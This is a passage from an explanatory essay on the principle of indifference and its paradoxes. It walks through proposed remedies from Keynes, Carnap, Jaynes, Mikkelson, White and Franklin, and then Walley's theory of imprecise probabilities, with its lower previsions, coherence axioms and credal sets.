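2. *No privileged partition.* For someone who knows nothing about the bag, the first assumption applies to "red, not red" and to "red, blue, other" alike.
3. *A single additive probability.* Each proposition has one number as its probability, the same on every list in which it appears, and the probabilities of exclusive alternatives add up.

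Any two of these are consistent. A subjectivist can give up the first, assign red a probability of 1/5 because that is how confident they feel, and make the probabilities of the remaining colours add up to 4/5. Carnap gave up the second by tying the probabilities to one language.

Norton gives up the third, the requirement that a state of ignorance be a probability distribution, and blames the paradoxes on it. He regards the principle of indifference as close to a platitude, since it requires only that we not believe one thing more than another without a reason. Without the third requirement, a person can have the same degree of belief in "red", in "blue" and in "red or blue", because degrees of belief no longer have to add. The logician George Boole had moved in this direction in the nineteenth century. In a passage that Keynes quotes, Boole says that the right expression for entire ignorance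 of an event is the indefinite form 0/0, not 1/2.

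## Can the right choice of partition rescue the principle?

Keynes kept the principle of indifference despite the contradictions. He thought they came from applying it to unsuitable lists of alternatives, and later in the same chapter of his *Treatise* he proposed a rule for excluding such lists. "Red" and "not red" make an unsuitable pair, because "not red" covers black, blue and many other colours, each the same kind of alternative as red. Later writers have also tried to keep a single probability for each proposition, some by looking for a better way to choose the alternatives and others by arguing that the paradox does less damage than it seems to.

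### Keynes: alternatives that cannot be split

Keynes required the alternatives to share a form, such as "the marble has colour x", and to be *indivisible*. An alternative is divisible if we know it is equivalent to "A or B", where A and B have that same form, exclude each other and are both possible on our evidence. "He lives in the British Isles" is divisible if Great Britain and Ireland also count as countries, so we can't use the principle to give it the same probability as "he lives in France". Keynes allowed equal probabilities again if we define "country" so that no country contains another. He saw this more as a reminder that the meanings of our words are part of our evidence than as a new restriction.

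The rule works well for an urn of ten numbered balls. "Ball 7 comes out" does not split into two statements about which ball comes out, so each ball has probability 1/10, and if we know that three are red, red has probability 3/10. The same approach can handle some biased coins. *On the Principle of Indifference* describes a machine that tosses a coin at any of ten speeds, starting with either side up, which makes twenty possible tosses. "Heads" and "tails" are not the right alternatives here, because each covers several possible tosses, so the rule instead gives each toss probability 1/20. A symmetrical coin lands heads on ten of the tosses, so heads has probability 1/2. If an uneven coin lands heads on eleven, heads has probability 11/20.

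In Walley's bag, "this marble comes out" is indivisible too, but we don't know how many of the marbles are red. We would need indivisible colours, which are hard to find. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that visible light covers a continuous range of wavelengths from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, and we can cut any interval in that range into smaller ones without end. "The marble is red" splits into "the marble is crimson", "the marble is scarlet" and so on. We could treat "colour" as Keynes treated "country" and define it to mean one of seven named bands of the rainbow. Red would then be indivisible and have probability 1/7, but only because we chose seven bands.

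Keynes accepted that the principle gives no number where we can find no indivisible alternatives. This troubled him less than it would have troubled Laplace, since he thought many probabilities had no numerical value anyway. His rule therefore removes the contradiction about the bag by giving no answer. It would give one if we knew, for example, that the maker used exactly five dyes and put one on each marble, but then we would no longer be ignorant of the possible colours. Norton objects to restrictions of this kind in general, because we may not know whether the condition holds. For example, someone may have no idea whether the maker used one blue dye or several.

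Norton also describes a case with finitely many possibilities. Thirteen squares form a diamond, in rows of one, three, five, three and one, and someone has picked a square by a method we don't know. "The square is in row x" passes the test of indivisibility because no row consists of two rows, and "the square is in column x" passes for the same reason. If the five rows are equally probable, the single squares at the top and bottom have probability 1/5 each. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5, but treating the columns equally would give it 1/5.

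Keynes could reply that we should treat the thirteen squares equally, because the rows contain different numbers of squares and so our evidence about the rows differs. This reply is sensible, but it relies on a judgement that the number of squares is relevant, since indivisibility alone does not exclude the rows.

That judgement causes a problem when Keynes applies it to an urn of four balls. There are six ways for half of them to be black and four ways for a quarter to be, so Keynes concluded that we should give equal probabilities to the complete lists of which ball has which colour, not to the possible proportions. But these lists are Carnap's state descriptions, and equal weights on them make learning from the draws impossible. *On the Principle of Indifference* reports Henry Kyburg's remark that this use of the principle is "perfectly analogous" to the one that resolved the book paradox.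 Someone who rejects "red, not red" because "not red" covers more cases has the same reason to reject equal weights on structure descriptions, and so loses the measure that makes learning from the draws possible.

### Carnap: widths in a space of colours

In the account so far, Carnap either gave every basic colour the same initial probability or counted how many basic kinds a property covered. His last work on induction, part of it published after his death in 1970, replaced counting with measurement. He assumed that attributes such as colours lie in a space in which similar ones are close together. Each colour word covers a region of the space, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of his new parameters as the region's relative "geometrical width". If γ_j (gamma) is the share of the space that colour j covers, the rule for the next observation becomes

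P(next is of colour j) = (n_j + λγ_j) / (n + λ),

which is the earlier formula with γ_j in place of 1/k.

Suppose red covers 0.2 of the space, blue 0.2 and all other colours 0.6. Red then starts with probability 0.2 instead of 1/3. If we split "other" into green, with 0.15, and a remainder with 0.45, red stays at 0.2. After Walley's six draws, one of which was red, and with λ at 2, the probability of red is (1 + 0.4)/8, or 0.175. We get the same total if we divide red into crimson and scarlet, because their widths add up to the width of red. The answer therefore no longer depends on how finely we divide the colours, which is a real improvement on the earlier system. But red and "other" get unequal probabilities although no observation favours either.

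But we still need a reason for giving red a width of 0.2. If red is the band from 600 to 700 nanometres, it covers a third of the visible range measured by wavelength. The same light has frequencies from about 430 to 500 terahertz, and in Norton's figures the whole visible range runs from 430 to 750, so red covers only 70/320, or 0.22, of the range measured by frequency. With λ at 2, the two widths lead to probabilities of 0.21 and 0.18 after the six draws. The gap is smaller than before the draws, but our ignorance about the bag gives us no reason to prefer wavelength to frequency.

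Marbles can be brown or white, which are not in the spectrum, so a space of perceived colours might suit them better. We could measure its regions by how many shades people can just tell apart. The widths would be definite, but they would differ for people with red-green colour blindness, and the probability of red marbles would depend on human eyesight. That might be reasonable if someone had chosen the marbles to cover the range of visible shades evenly, but we have no reason to think anyone did. The widths are more useful for judging how alike two attributes are. Another of Carnap's parameters measures this similarity, so that seeing a scarlet marble can raise the probability of crimson more than that of blue.

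Carnap discussed the choice of language in connection with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to green things first examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so if "grue" were a basic word in our language, we would expect emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Carnap could reject such a language because "grue" combines a description of a thing with a reference to time. "Red", "blue", "scarlet" and "not red" all describe things without referring to place or time, so this objection does not help us choose a language for the bag.

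Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, treats Carnap's project as an attempt to replace a vague everyday concept with a precise one, and finds most of the common criticisms spurious and the rest not fundamental. On that view, having to make choices that ordinary usage leaves open is not a failing. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, argues, however, that if the rules of inductive logic allow many probability functions, they permit each of them without requiring any. At best, the set of all permitted functions would then deserve the name "logical probability". This seems right about the bag, where a person may adopt a width of 0.2 for red without error but cannot claim that it follows from logic alone.

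### Jaynes: the same answer to the same problem

The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes started from the requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. If we can transform a problem, by relabelling its outcomes or changing its units, into one about which we have exactly the same information, we must assign the same probabilities in both versions. Sometimes only one assignment meets this requirement. Jaynes set out the method in 1968 and applied it to a famous puzzle in 1973.

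The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a randomly drawn chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle, and he gave three answers.

- If one end of the chord is fixed and all angles from it are equally probable, the answer is 1/3.
- If all distances of the chord from the centre are equally probable, the answer is 1/2, because the chord is longer than the side whenever that distance is less than half the radius.
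- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the inner circle of half the radius has a quarter of the area.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Jaynes replied that the details it leaves out help to determine the answer. He pictured someone throwing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. The question does not specify the circle's orientation, size or exact position, so small changes in any of these should not affect the answer. If rotating the circle makes no difference, the density of midpoints can depend only on r, their distance from the centre. If changing the circle's size makes no difference either, the chance that a chord's midpoint lies within distance r of the centre must be (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is some positive number. This excludes the answer of 1/3, which comes from a distribution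 of another shape. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q, and q = 2, which spreads the midpoints evenly over the area, is still possible. If moving the circle slightly to one side also makes no difference, q must be 1, and the probability is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tested this by throwing straws, and their 128 successful throws agreed closely with the prediction.

Jaynes's result is impressive because it derives a testable frequency from what the question leaves out. But it depends on treating those omissions as facts about the procedure. Someone who uses a spinner to pick two points on the circumference, then joins them, will get long chords a third of the time. The straws follow Jaynes's answer because a person throwing from a distance can't aim precisely enough for a small shift of the circle to matter, and we knew that before the experiment.

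For a finite list of outcomes, the transformations are ways of exchanging the labels. If our information about heads and tails is the same, exchanging them leaves the problem unchanged, and each gets 1/2. If we add landing on the edge as a third outcome, treating all three labels as exchangeable would give the edge 1/3. We reject that answer because we know how thin coins are, so our information about the edge is not the same as our information about the faces.

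Jaynes's requirement does not choose between the two lists for the bag, which has nothing comparable to the movable circle. Red gets probability 1/2 if we treat "red" and "not red" as interchangeable, and 1/3 if we treat "red", "blue" and "other" that way. Exchanging labels cannot turn one list into the other, because that takes splitting or merging items. We could strengthen the requirement to demand the same answer after any splitting or merging, but treating the items equally on every list is what produced the contradiction.

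Jaynes also recommended *maximum entropy*, a rule that chooses the most evenly spread probabilities that agree with the information we have. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log p. If we have only a list of k colours, entropy is greatest when each colour has probability 1/k, so the rule's answer also depends on the list.

### Wine as a share of the glass

Continuous quantities have more structure in which to look for symmetries. In *Dissolving the Wine/Water Paradox* (2004), Jeffrey Mikkelson considered a mixture in which the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3, and asked how probable it is that the mixture contains at most twice as much wine as water. A uniform distribution over the ratio of wine to water gives 5/8, but a uniform distribution over the ratio of water to wine gives 15/16. Mikkelson proposed applying the principle to the quantities of liquid, on which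 both ratios depend. In a glass of fixed volume, wine makes up between 1/4 and 3/4 of the liquid. There is at most twice as much wine as water when wine makes up at most 2/3 of the liquid, so the probability is (2/3 − 1/4) / (3/4 − 1/4) = 5/6.

It makes no difference whether we use the share of wine or the share of water, because each is 1 minus the other, so equal intervals of one correspond to equal intervals of the other. Mikkelson's proposal therefore treats the two liquids alike, as do at least two other approaches. Jaynes's method for quantities whose unit is arbitrary gives equal probabilities to equal intervals of the ratio's logarithm. In another approach, we suppose that someone poured between nothing and a litre of each liquid independently, with all amounts equally probable, and then told us that the ratio lay between 1/3 and 3.

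| What has evenly spread probabilities | No more wine than water | At most twice as much wine as water |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of wine to water | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Ratio of water to wine | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Share of wine in a fixed volume (Mikkelson) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Volumes of wine and water, poured separately | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The last three rows all give 1/2 for the first question because exchanging the liquids makes no difference to any of them. That symmetry doesn't settle the second question, and their answers to it differ, though by much less than those of the first two rows. Mikkelson has a plausible reason to prefer quantities to ratios, but "quantities" could mean the share of a full glass or the amounts that went into it, and these lead to 0.83 and 0.88. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, adds several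 solutions to Mikkelson's and concludes that it is meaningless to ask for a probability apart from the sample space that contains the event.

*A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (2023) combines maximum entropy with Benford's law. According to this law, about 30% of the numbers in many collections of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, as we would expect if the quantities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The paper interprets the principle of indifference as standing for a family of maximum-entropy solutions. This may well be a good way to handle a quantity we know little about, but Benford's law was discovered from the figures people collect, so anyone who relies on it is no longer reasoning from ignorance alone. The law also doesn't apply to categories such as the colours of marbles.

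### White: the paradox needs only evidence

Roger White argued in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) that the paradox is not a problem for the principle of indifference in particular, because we can derive an absurdity from the same judgements about evidence without using the principle. He did not try to find the right list. His example was a square no more than two feet wide, which we can classify by width or by area, but the argument also works for the bag. Two propositions are *evidentially symmetric* if our evidence supports neither more than the other.

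1. "Red" and "not red" are evidentially symmetric.
2. "Red", "blue" and "other" are evidentially symmetric.
3. Propositions that we know to be equivalent are evidentially symmetric, as "not red" and "blue or other" are.
4. If A is symmetric with B, and B with C, then A is symmetric with C.
5. So "blue" is symmetric with "red", "red" with "not red", and "not red" with "blue or other". By step 4, "blue" is symmetric with "blue or other".

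The conclusion looks absurd. "Blue or other" is true whenever "blue" is, and also in further cases that we have as much reason to expect as blue, so our evidence should support it more. Yet none of the five steps mentions a probability or a degree of belief. White concluded that one of the first two premises must be false. The principle requires equal credences only for evidentially symmetric propositions, so if "red" and "not red" are not symmetric, it does not require a credence of 1/2 in each. The PhilArchive abstract of Greg Novack's *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (2010) likewise describes this strategy as denying that the principle's condition holds in the supposed counterexamples.

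The argument depends heavily on step 4. Novack, who also accepts the principle, objects to this step by analogy with things we can't tell apart. A may look the same as B, and B the same as C, although A and C look different. A similar problem arises when evidence is hard to compare. Our evidence supports heads more strongly for a coin with a known 51% chance of heads than for a fair one. But someone who doesn't know what a Platythliptic Coefficient is may find no more and no less reason to believe Jevons's statement that one is positive than to expect heads from either coin. Under the definition above, the statement would be symmetric with heads on each coin, though heads on one coin is not symmetric with heads on the other.

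White can restore step 4 by taking "symmetric" to mean that the evidence supports both propositions to exactly the same degree. But then having no evidence about the marbles does not establish either of the first two premises, because finding nothing to favour red over not red is different from finding that they have equal support. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, a recent paper on indifference and the laws of nature, draws a similar distinction between two principles. Under the stronger one, all the possibilities we recognise are symmetric with one another when we have no evidence. The weaker one requires equal credences for symmetric propositions but leaves open which propositions are symmetric. The paper names Keynes and White as advocates of the weaker principle, and Richard Pettigrew as having argued for the stronger.

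White's argument is a good defence of the weaker principle, but it is disputed. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that the defence fails, and Norton would accept the conclusion in step 5, since he thinks that complete ignorance supports "blue" and "blue or other" equally. Even if White is right, his defence doesn't give us a probability for red. The obvious premise to reject is the first, because "not red" covers more colours than "red". But by the same reasoning, "other" covers more colours than "blue", which undermines the second premise, and "blue" covers more than "navy". We would have to find a list on which the evidence is symmetric, which was our original problem.

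### Franklin: better and worse priors

James Franklin (*Resurrecting Logical Probability*, 2001) thinks critics demand too much of logical probability. They assume that if probability is a logical relation, every problem must have a single correct prior, obviously given by symmetry. Franklin requires only that logical considerations make some priors better than others. He compares this with ethics, where most people think we can criticise some moral systems without holding that exactly one is right.

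Franklin argues that even if equal probabilities over some quantity T are reasonable, and so are equal probabilities over T², equal probabilities over T¹⁰⁰ need not be. Suppose T lies between 0 and 1. The probability that it is below 1/2 is 0.5 on the first assignment, 0.25 on the second and less than one in 10³⁰ on the third. For the bag, one could get an extreme prior by distinguishing a billion colours and applying m-star to them. If red is one of these colours, then even after a thousand red marbles in a thousand draws, the probability that the next is red would be only about one in a million. We don't need to know the correct prior to see that this one is unreasonable. Franklin makes this point against subjectivists, who officially allow any prior but in practice want one that experience can change.

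Franklin also looks for information in the meanings of words. He would refuse to give a number for the probability that "this bird is red" on no evidence. But he notes that words like "red" sort things into categories, so we should expect only a minority of things to fall into any one of them. This counts against giving red a probability of 1/2, but it does not help us choose between 1/4 and 1/10. He criticises Carnap for overlooking such information and calls Carnap's priors a "blind alley" that came from a fixation on syntax.

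Franklin offers one argument that would give exact probabilities. An opponent tells us that a bean is in one of three boxes, lets us set the odds, and may then choose which box holds it. To minimize our worst possible loss, we should give each box a probability of 1/3. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on knowing the number of boxes, and we don't know how many to use for the colours in the bag.

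His other defence, which uses Keynes's idea of *weight*, the amount of evidence behind a probability, is that disagreement about priors often does no harm. A coin that looks symmetrical and a coin that has also landed heads about 500 times in 1,000 both have probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the first probability has much less weight, and a modest run of tosses would change it. Where weight is low, new evidence soon matters more than the prior, so it makes little difference whether two people started from 1/2 or 1/3.

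Sometimes the disagreement doesn't change the conclusion, even when no further evidence will come. Franklin describes a lawsuit over a head-on collision that killed both drivers and had no witnesses. The court had to decide whether the second driver was probably negligent, either alone or along with the first. By symmetry, "only the first was negligent" and "only the second was negligent" have the same probability, x. Suppose at least one driver was negligent, and let y be the probability that both were, so that 2x + y = 1. The probability that the second driver was negligent is then x + y, or (1 + y)/2, which is more than a half for any y above zero, so people who disagree widely about y can still reach the same verdict.

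How far this helps with the bag depends on the question. After one red in six draws, people who started by distinguishing two, three or ten colours will all say that the next marble is probably not red. But if they use m-star to price a bet on red, those who distinguished two colours will pay twice as much as those who distinguished ten. Franklin allows that a prior of little weight may be imprecise, and mentions Walley's methods as one way of calculating with such priors.

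## What did Walley think was wrong with a single number?

Walley thought it was a mistake to insist on a single probability, whereas Carnap, Jaynes and Mikkelson looked for better ways of arriving at one. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), he compared four ways of representing uncertainty in computer programs that use specialists' knowledge to give advice. He asked how anyone could assess a precise probability that the first ball drawn from an urn of unknown coloured balls will be red. He thought that when we have little information about an event, any precise probability for it is inappropriate.

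Walley objected to the Bayesian assumption that a person should always have the same rate for betting on an event as for betting against it. He called this the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and found none of the arguments for it compelling. Bayesians make this assumption before they apply the rules of the probability calculus, and he called those rules uncontroversial for anyone who can assess precise probabilities for all events. He also thought Bayesian theory did very well on clarity of meaning and on consistency.

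### One price or two

The assumption is easiest to see in the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who identified a person's credences with the prices they would put on bets. Wheeler describes how this works in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*. Suppose your credence that the marble will be red is 0.7. Then you regard 70 cents as worth exactly as much as a ticket that pays 1 euro if the marble is red and nothing otherwise. You must be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price, whichever an opponent chooses. De Finetti showed that unless your prices obey the laws of probability, the opponent can choose a set of trades on which you are certain to lose.

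This is a strong argument that two-sided prices should obey those laws. But it does not show that a person must have two-sided prices, because de Finetti made that a rule of the game. In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith changed the rule so that a person names one price for buying and another for selling, and Peter Williams did the same independently in the 1970s. Walley developed this idea into a general theory.

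Suppose someone has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6 that a marble is red. They are disposed to bet on red at any rate below 0.2, so they would pay 15 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the marble is red and nothing otherwise. They are disposed to bet against red at any rate above 0.6, so they would sell the same ticket for 70 cents. At 40 cents they are undecided, and Walley holds that it may be reasonable for them to choose either way.

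Selling a ticket on red for 70 cents has the same results as buying a ticket on "not red" for 30 cents. So the upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, and in this example "not red" has a lower probability of 0.4. The lower probabilities of red and "not red" add up to 0.6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), we can take the missing 0.4 as the degree to which the evidence gives no information about red. Someone's precise credences in red and "not red" would always add up to 1, however little they knew.

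Walley said the limits can be cautious, in reply to critics who complained that giving two numbers takes twice as much precision as giving one. We can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without knowing the years of his birth and death. Similarly, a person who is sure they would pay 20 cents for the ticket can give 0.2 as a lower probability without working out whether they would also pay 23.

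### What consistency requires

A person who will pay no more than 20 cents for a ticket on red, and no more than 40 cents for a ticket on "not red", might look inconsistent, since one of the tickets must pay a euro. To decide whether they are, we need a standard of consistency that does not assume precision. Walley states his for *gambles*, which are rewards whose size depends on which possibility is actual. A ticket on red is a gamble that pays 1 on red and 0 otherwise. Let L(X) be the upper limit of the prices a person is willing to pay for gamble X, so that they will pay any price below it. Walley calls this the *lower prevision* of X. The *upper prevision*, U(X), is the lower limit of the prices at which they will sell X. U(X) = −L(−X), because selling X amounts to buying −X.

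If a person has a buying price for every gamble, their prices are coherent when they satisfy three axioms.

1. L(X) ≥ min X, where min X is the smallest reward X can bring. If a gamble always pays at least 3, anyone who buys it for less than 3 is certain to come out ahead, so they should be willing to.
2. L(cX) = cL(X) for any positive number c. Whether a gamble is acceptable should not depend on the unit in which we express its rewards.
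3. L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y). Someone who is willing to buy X at one price and Y at another should be willing to make both purchases, and the two together amount to buying X + Y for the sum of the prices.

Walley points out that the second and third axioms are reasonable only if the rewards are in units of *utility*, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much to the person as the last. The axioms can fail for money. A person may be willing to stake 20 cents on a marble but not 20,000 euros at the same odds. Theorists often avoid this problem by supposing that the rewards are lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of one.

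The person with the bag is consistent by these axioms. They are unsure what a ticket on red or a ticket on "not red" is worth, but the two together pay exactly 1 euro, so they should be willing to pay up to 1 euro for the pair. The third axiom allows this to be more than the sum of what they would pay for each ticket separately.

In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda gives an example of prices that do break the rules. A game-show contestant will draw a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. A second pays 9,000 for black, 5,000 for red and nothing for green. If he pays 5,000 for the first and 5,500 for the second, he spends 10,500 euros and can win at most 10,000, so he loses money whichever ball he draws.

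Coherence also excludes some prices that do not lead to a certain loss. Suppose the contestant would pay up to 5,000 for the first prize and up to 4,000 for the second, but would not sell the second for less than 6,000. Nobody can combine these prices into a sure loss for him. But buying the first prize for 5,000 changes his wealth by +5,000 if green comes up, 0 if red does and −5,000 if black does. Selling the second for 5,000 would change it by +5,000, 0 and −4,000, which is better if black comes up and otherwise the same. Since he accepts the purchase, he should also accept the sale, so his selling price of 6,000 is too high.

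The axioms also show what precision adds. For any coherent prices,

L(X) + L(Y) ≤ L(X + Y) ≤ U(X + Y) ≤ U(X) + U(Y).

If a person's buying and selling prices are always the same, the first and last of these sums are equal, so the two in the middle must equal them too. The value of X + Y is then the value of X plus the value of Y. For tickets on exclusive events, this is the additivity of probability. The contradiction about the marbles depended on both additivity and equal treatment of the colours, and on Walley's account additivity follows from coherence only if a person already accepts the dogma of precision. A person can reject the dogma and still satisfy all three axioms.

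Miranda distinguishes internal rationality, which requires a person's assessments to fit together, from external rationality, which requires them to fit the evidence. A credence of exactly 1/2 in red is coherent, and so is 1/3, but Walley objects that someone who has never looked in the bag has no evidence to support either.

### Symmetry of evidence and evidence of symmetry

De Cooman and Miranda (2007), in *Symmetry of Models Versus Models of Symmetry*, develop a distinction from Walley's 1991 book between "symmetry of evidence" and "evidence of symmetry". They describe two situations, one in which you know nothing about a coin, which might be fair, heavily loaded, two-headed or two-tailed, and another in which you know that the coin and the way of tossing it are completely symmetrical. In both cases, swapping the words "heads" and "tails" should not change your opinions. The only precise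 probabilities unchanged by the swap are 1/2 and 1/2, so a person with precise credences has to represent both situations the same way.

De Cooman and Miranda then offer a choice between two gambles. The first pays you 1 euro for heads and costs you 1 euro for tails, and the second does the reverse. If you know the coin is symmetrical, you have reason to think the gambles equally valuable, and you are indifferent between them. If you know nothing about the coin, you have no reason to prefer either gamble, but you also have no reason to think them equally valuable, so you are undecided. Someone with precise credences must either prefer one gamble or be indifferent, so when their evidence favours neither, they have to act as if they were indifferent. De Cooman and Miranda think Laplace's principle is wrong because it treats a lack of reasons to decide as indifference.

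We can tell indecision from indifference by adding 10 cents to the first gamble, whichever way the coin lands. Anyone who was indifferent should now take it, because even a small bonus breaks a tie. But choosing it over the second gamble leaves you 2.10 euros better off with heads and 1.90 worse off with tails, which is worthwhile on average only if heads has a probability above 0.475. If your lower probability for heads is 0.3, the bonus need not make you prefer the first gamble. A person who gives both heads and tails an interval of 0.3 to 0.7 still keeps the symmetry that made the principle of indifference attractive, without treating it as knowledge about the coin.

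Another complaint is that a single probability doesn't show how much a person has learned. Bernard points out that with two categories, the usual symmetrical priors give the same uncertainty about the next observation before any data as after 100 observations of each kind. Under Carnap's m-star, for example, the probability of red is (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 1/2 before the first draw. After 200 draws, 100 of them red, it is (100 + 1)/(200 + 2) = 1/2, although the person now knows a great deal about the bag.

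Bayesians have an answer to this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name *resiliency*. As with Franklin's two coins, new evidence changes the two probabilities by different amounts. If the next marble is red, m-star raises the first from 1/2 to 2/3 and the second only from 1/2 to 0.502. So a person's precise credences do reflect the difference in evidence, if we count their conditional probabilities as well as their credence about the next draw.

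The answer shows that precise credences can preserve the difference, but it does not help with a single bet on the next draw. Many people would rather bet on the bag from which they have seen 200 marbles than on the one they know nothing about. Someone who maximises expected value with a probability of 1/2 for both bags has no reason to share that preference. The encyclopedia notes that one could change the rule of choice to favour resilient probabilities, but that this would depart from orthodox theory as much as Walley does.

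Intervals have a similar weakness. Walley says that the width of an interval can reflect either a lack of information or conflicting information. If one expert gives red a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, the most precise assessment acceptable to both is the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. Someone with no experts and only a little vague information might have the same interval, so the interval alone does not distinguish between the two cases, much as 1/2 does not distinguish between the two coins.

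### The football match

Walley's best-known example involves some knowledge, though not enough for precise probabilities. A home team can win, draw or lose, and someone makes three judgements:

- the team will probably not win;
- a win is more probable than a draw;
- a draw is more probable than a loss.

Walley first translates each judgement into a disposition to bet. "Probably not a win" means that the person would give up one unit if the team wins in return for gaining one unit if it doesn't. "A win is more probable than a draw" means that they would give up one unit for a draw in return for one unit for a win, and the third judgement works in the same way. He then looks for all the precise probabilities w, d and l for win, draw and loss that agree with these dispositions:

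w ≤ 1/2, w ≥ d, d ≥ l, and w + d + l = 1.

These form the person's *credal set*. Since a win is at least as probable as either of the other results, w is at least 1/3, and the first judgement limits it to at most 1/2. A draw and a loss have a combined probability of at least 1/2, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss, so d is at least 1/4. A loss is the least probable result, with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1/3. On a graph, the credal set is a triangle with corners at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2, 0).

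A Bayesian has to choose one point in this triangle. The person could make further judgements until only one point was left, but Walley says they may not know enough to do so, in which case any numbers they chose would be arbitrary. Maximum entropy gives the corner at which all three results have probability 1/3. Walley objects that the rule would have given the same probabilities if the person had known nothing about the match. He adds that other rules give other points. For example, one could treat every point in the triangle as equally probable and take the average.

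| Result | Interval from the three judgements | Maximum entropy | Average over the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Draw | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Loss | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The even distribution chosen by maximum entropy is consistent with the judgements only if "more probable" allows for equality, as Walley's inequalities do. But someone who says that a win is more probable than a loss is unlikely to value tickets on the two equally. The average over the triangle preserves the order of the three results, but it depends on treating equal areas of the triangle as equally probable, which is another use of the principle of indifference.

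The example also shows why Walley built his theory on gambles rather than on intervals for events. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines giving someone only the three intervals in the table. They could not recover the original judgements, because the intervals also allow w = 1/3, d = 1/2 and l = 1/6, which makes a draw more probable than a win. Suppose a gamble pays 1 for a win, costs 1 for a draw and brings nothing for a loss. The person who made the judgements should accept it for free, since its lowest expected value is 0. Someone who knows only the intervals finds a lowest expected value of −1/6. If both now learn that the team did not lose, the first person's lower probability for a win is 1/2 and the second's is 2/5. An interval for each event is therefore a convenient summary of a person's opinions, but the credal set can contain more information.

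### Not a range for a hidden number

An interval from 0.2 to 0.6 can naturally be read to mean that the probability of red is some unknown number in that range. Many earlier writers on upper and lower probabilities read intervals this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* gives the example of the British statistician I. J. Good, whose view people usually call the "black box" model. The box contains a precise probability function that we can't inspect, and it gives us only comparisons such as "this is more likely than that". The encyclopedia adds that Good may have meant the box only as an aid to calculation.

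Walley rejected this reading as misleading and unnecessary. It is misleading because in most problems we can't say what kind of thing the hidden probability would be. The interval is not an estimate of the actual proportion of red marbles in the bag, because someone with a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6 may think it quite possible that every marble is red. The hidden number would have to be the person's own true credence, or the credence that the evidence really supports, and we have no reason to think that either exists. Walley returned to the example of Aristotle. We may learn more about the dates of his life, but we will never narrow it to a single point in time, because a lifetime spans many years.

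The reading is unnecessary because the betting interpretation already gives the two numbers a meaning, and Walley justified his axioms using that interpretation alone. Any coherent set of buying prices provably equals the lowest expected values over some set of precise probability functions, so we can use the triangle to calculate prices for the football match. But Walley regarded the triangle as a mathematical representation of the person's opinions, so it does not follow that one of its points is the correct one.

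Walley allowed exceptions, such as when a colleague has precise credences but has told us only some of them. Our limits are then bounds on an unknown number. The two readings also differ in practice, because they lead to different ways of representing a judgement that two events are independent.

Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise credences from the 1970s onwards, says in a passage quoted in the historical appendix that a person may refuse to give a definite probability because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence would make any definite number arbitrary, not because they are unclear about their own opinions. Miranda's survey calls a lack of preference *indeterminacy* and a difficulty in finding out or stating one's own probabilities *incompleteness*. Thinking harder may resolve incompleteness, but it can't supply the evidence that is missing in the case of the bag.

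### "But you have to choose"

Bayesians often reply that we can't avoid precise probabilities because we can't avoid decisions. If someone offers you a ticket on red for 40 cents, you will either buy it or not. Buying shows you think it's worth at least 40 cents, and declining shows you think it's worth no more. With enough offers, we could find the exact price at which you switch, and that price is your probability.

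Walley accepted that you must either buy the ticket or decline it, but denied that your choice reveals a precise opinion. When the price lies between your lower and upper probabilities, either choice may be reasonable, so buying the ticket shows only that you considered it permissible. You could decline the same ticket tomorrow without having changed your mind about the bag. In his 1991 book he wrote that when we have little or no information, we can't expect reasoning, however clever, to identify a most probable hypothesis or a "uniquely reasonable course of action". Because we have to act, we must sometimes choose without sufficient reason, and a probability inferred from such a choice is no guide to what the evidence supports.

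Wheeler notes that a person who is undecided at 40 cents may still buy or sell. Their credences require neither, and something else may settle the choice, such as a further alternative that is clearly worse. It is harder to say how a person with imprecise credences should choose in general, and theorists have proposed several competing rules.

A person with precise credences finds at least one side of every bet acceptable, at any price, because a bet's expected value for one side is the negative of its expected value for the other. Someone holding a closed bag, which they may have filled themselves, could name any price for a ticket on red, and the person with precise credences would be willing either to buy or to sell at that price. Most of us would prefer to do neither.

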